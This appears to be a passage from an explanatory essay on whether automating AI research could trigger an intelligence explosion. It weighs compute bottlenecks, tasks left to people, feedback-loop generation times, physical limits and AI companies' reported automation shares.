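| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ can't be negative in the model, so the right-hand column amounts to zero with some noise. If that column is correct, AI labour alone can't make software progress accelerate unless β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as it advances. If β were negative, human researchers would have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

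Whitfill and Wu say the results are similar in every check, but with different computing prices the first model's σ falls to 0.89, just across the threshold. The second model has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing. They assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies varied it. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

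The disagreement is over whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Better algorithms don't settle it, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier models in the same proportion. Better extrapolation would help, because a company that could predict frontier results from models a thousandth of the size could run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that others may not carry over to larger ones.

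Even if σ is below 1, research can speed up a lot before computing becomes the limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates that with a σ of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. AI systems that do research also need computing to run on, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a possible bottleneck separate from the computing needed for experiments and for training new models.

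### Tasks left to people

Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers made some tasks almost effortless, and the remaining tasks came to limit how much people could do. Much the same happened in chip design, where software took over drawing layouts and checking now takes most of the time.

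Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks weak links. In their model every task is essential, and σ now measures how well one task can replace another. Suppose that AI takes over tasks that make up a share s of costs, and does them with unlimited productivity. If σ is below 1, output rises only by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

With σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s), the same as Amdahl's law. Automating all thinking work, which they put at about a third of the American economy, would then raise output by 50%. With their preferred σ of 0.3, the increase would be less than 20%.

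By the same formula, if thinking is 60% of the input to chip research and σ is 0.5, unlimited AI thinking speeds up the research by at most 2.5 times until companies buy more wafers and machines. The limit is higher where people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. A programmer who no longer writes code can plan experiments, but an engineer can't replace a wafer. The table shows both cases for σ = 0.5.

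| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest speed-up if nobody moves | Greatest speed-up if people move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last few per cent of tasks matter most, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI takes them over. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income in the model becomes infinite only when AI has taken over the last tasks, in about 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner, and predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the simulation. The historical data behind the simulation are also weak, because Jones and Tonetti measured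 past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates the required speed for AI software when computing and human staff are fixed. Each time cumulative research input doubles, the limit set by the tasks left to people must more than double, as in the right-hand column of the table. The amount of research that AI can do with the same computing must also more than double, because automating more tasks without gains in efficiency only spreads the computing more thinly.

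Tadepalli estimates the first from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long people took on METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software rather than more computing. On these figures, the limit doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of research input, more than the one doubling required.

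The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, so on this evidence the tasks left to people are the smaller obstacle.

That conclusion relies on a long extrapolation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that METR's tasks take a person 16 hours at most. A research project can take months, and choosing what to work on may be hard for AI for reasons other than how long it takes. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training.

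### The time between rounds

Delays between research and production hardly affect the value of r measured during steady growth, but they matter much more if AI multiplies research effort within months. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than thirty years to go from its first images to mass production, and a new fab takes years to build. By contrast, a company can use better AI software in its own research almost at once.

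Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time. His examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software around an AI model, to decades, for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the research process, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower ones advance too.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own chips. If the first doubling takes two years, chip speed becomes infinite after four. A minimum generation time prevents this. If no doubling can take less than three months, chips are 16 times faster after 3.75 years and then double in speed every three months. That is 16-fold growth a year, but the growth rate stops rising.

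Ord proves a general version of this result. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, no quantity can become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement in each generation. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a bigger percentage gain than the last. He thinks a likely path is acceleration, then exponential growth at a pace set by machines, and finally a levelling off. Even without further acceleration, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

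The minimum time is probably longer for chips than for software. A test wafer can take about 13 weeks to make, and a new manufacturing process needs several rounds of tests. Training a leading AI model also takes about three months, but companies can keep improving a model after its main training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies long training runs and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles to a software explosion, and describes plausible ways around both. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

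### How much room is left

Technologies can also run out of room to improve, which the law of motion does not account for. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current approach and a million-fold near Landauer's limit. At 35% a year, those gains would take 13 and 39 years. If AI did all the research, r were 4 and nothing else slowed progress, the 100-fold gain would take less than four years.

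The steadiness of Moore's law up to 2014 is weak evidence that chips were far from a limit, because a limit could have had almost no visible effect on the data until shortly before it slowed progress substantially. In the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has reached. A technology at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. A technology that starts out at the pace of Moore's law takes about six years to go from a tenth of the ceiling to half, and over that time its growth rate falls from 90% to 50% of the original.

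Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, so progress could stall until someone develops a different kind of hardware. Even the best possible neural network may likewise use a given amount of computing power less effectively than is theoretically possible. AI systems may also lack training data for some skills. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin and still stop well before reaching any ultimate limit.

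### Where AI has an advantage

Other differences make acceleration more likely than the chip record suggests. When an industry hires quickly, its newer researchers may be less able than the existing ones, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate for the United States as a whole. A company can run more copies of its best AI researcher without lowering its researchers' average ability. The copies also won't leave to start rival companies, and Trammell says this could speed up research a great deal in some growth models.

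But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He calls this a severe limitation of current systems, though he expects companies will eventually be able to make teams of AI researchers more varied in their thinking than human teams.

AI researchers can also become more capable, which may matter more than an increase in their number. Chip engineers in 2014 had much better tools than those in 1971, but they were not a more intelligent kind of researcher. The law of motion adds all research input into a single total, which implies that enough beginners can match any expert. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and says that no number of first-year computer science students could match the research of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

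If Tadepalli is right, a more capable AI system adds more to research than a count of researchers would show. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons r for AI could be higher than current estimates. By the same argument, millions of copies of a weaker system may add little until AI can do what the best researchers do.

### What AI companies have measured

AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic published the most detailed measurement in September 2026. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. It found that AI completed 26% of the work in August with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that AI had already written over 80% of the company's approved code by May, so writing code is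 much easier for AI than completing research work.

Chan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests from the same month, GPT-6 failed some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Other reports describe how widely companies use AI, but a company can use it almost everywhere without its research going much faster. According to Chan and colleagues, Google uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though the extent varies by task. OpenAI uses it in practically all parts of the company.

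AI companies report that AI has sped up their research. Tadepalli points out that each company publishes different statistics, and that it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter most for forecasting an explosion.

The share of research work that AI does gives a rough upper limit on the speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and staff moved to the rest, research would speed up by at most 1.8 times with σ = 0.5. The real gain must be smaller, because AI takes time and computing, and people have to check its work. Part of that gain may only offset the rising difficulty of research, as much of the gain from better computers did in chipmaking. AI could then do a large share of a company's research without speeding up its progress much.

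Better evidence would come from comparing the pace of progress with everything that goes into it. Bloom and colleagues could do this for chips because company accounts recorded research spending over four decades. For AI, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. They describe current reporting as incomplete and uneven.
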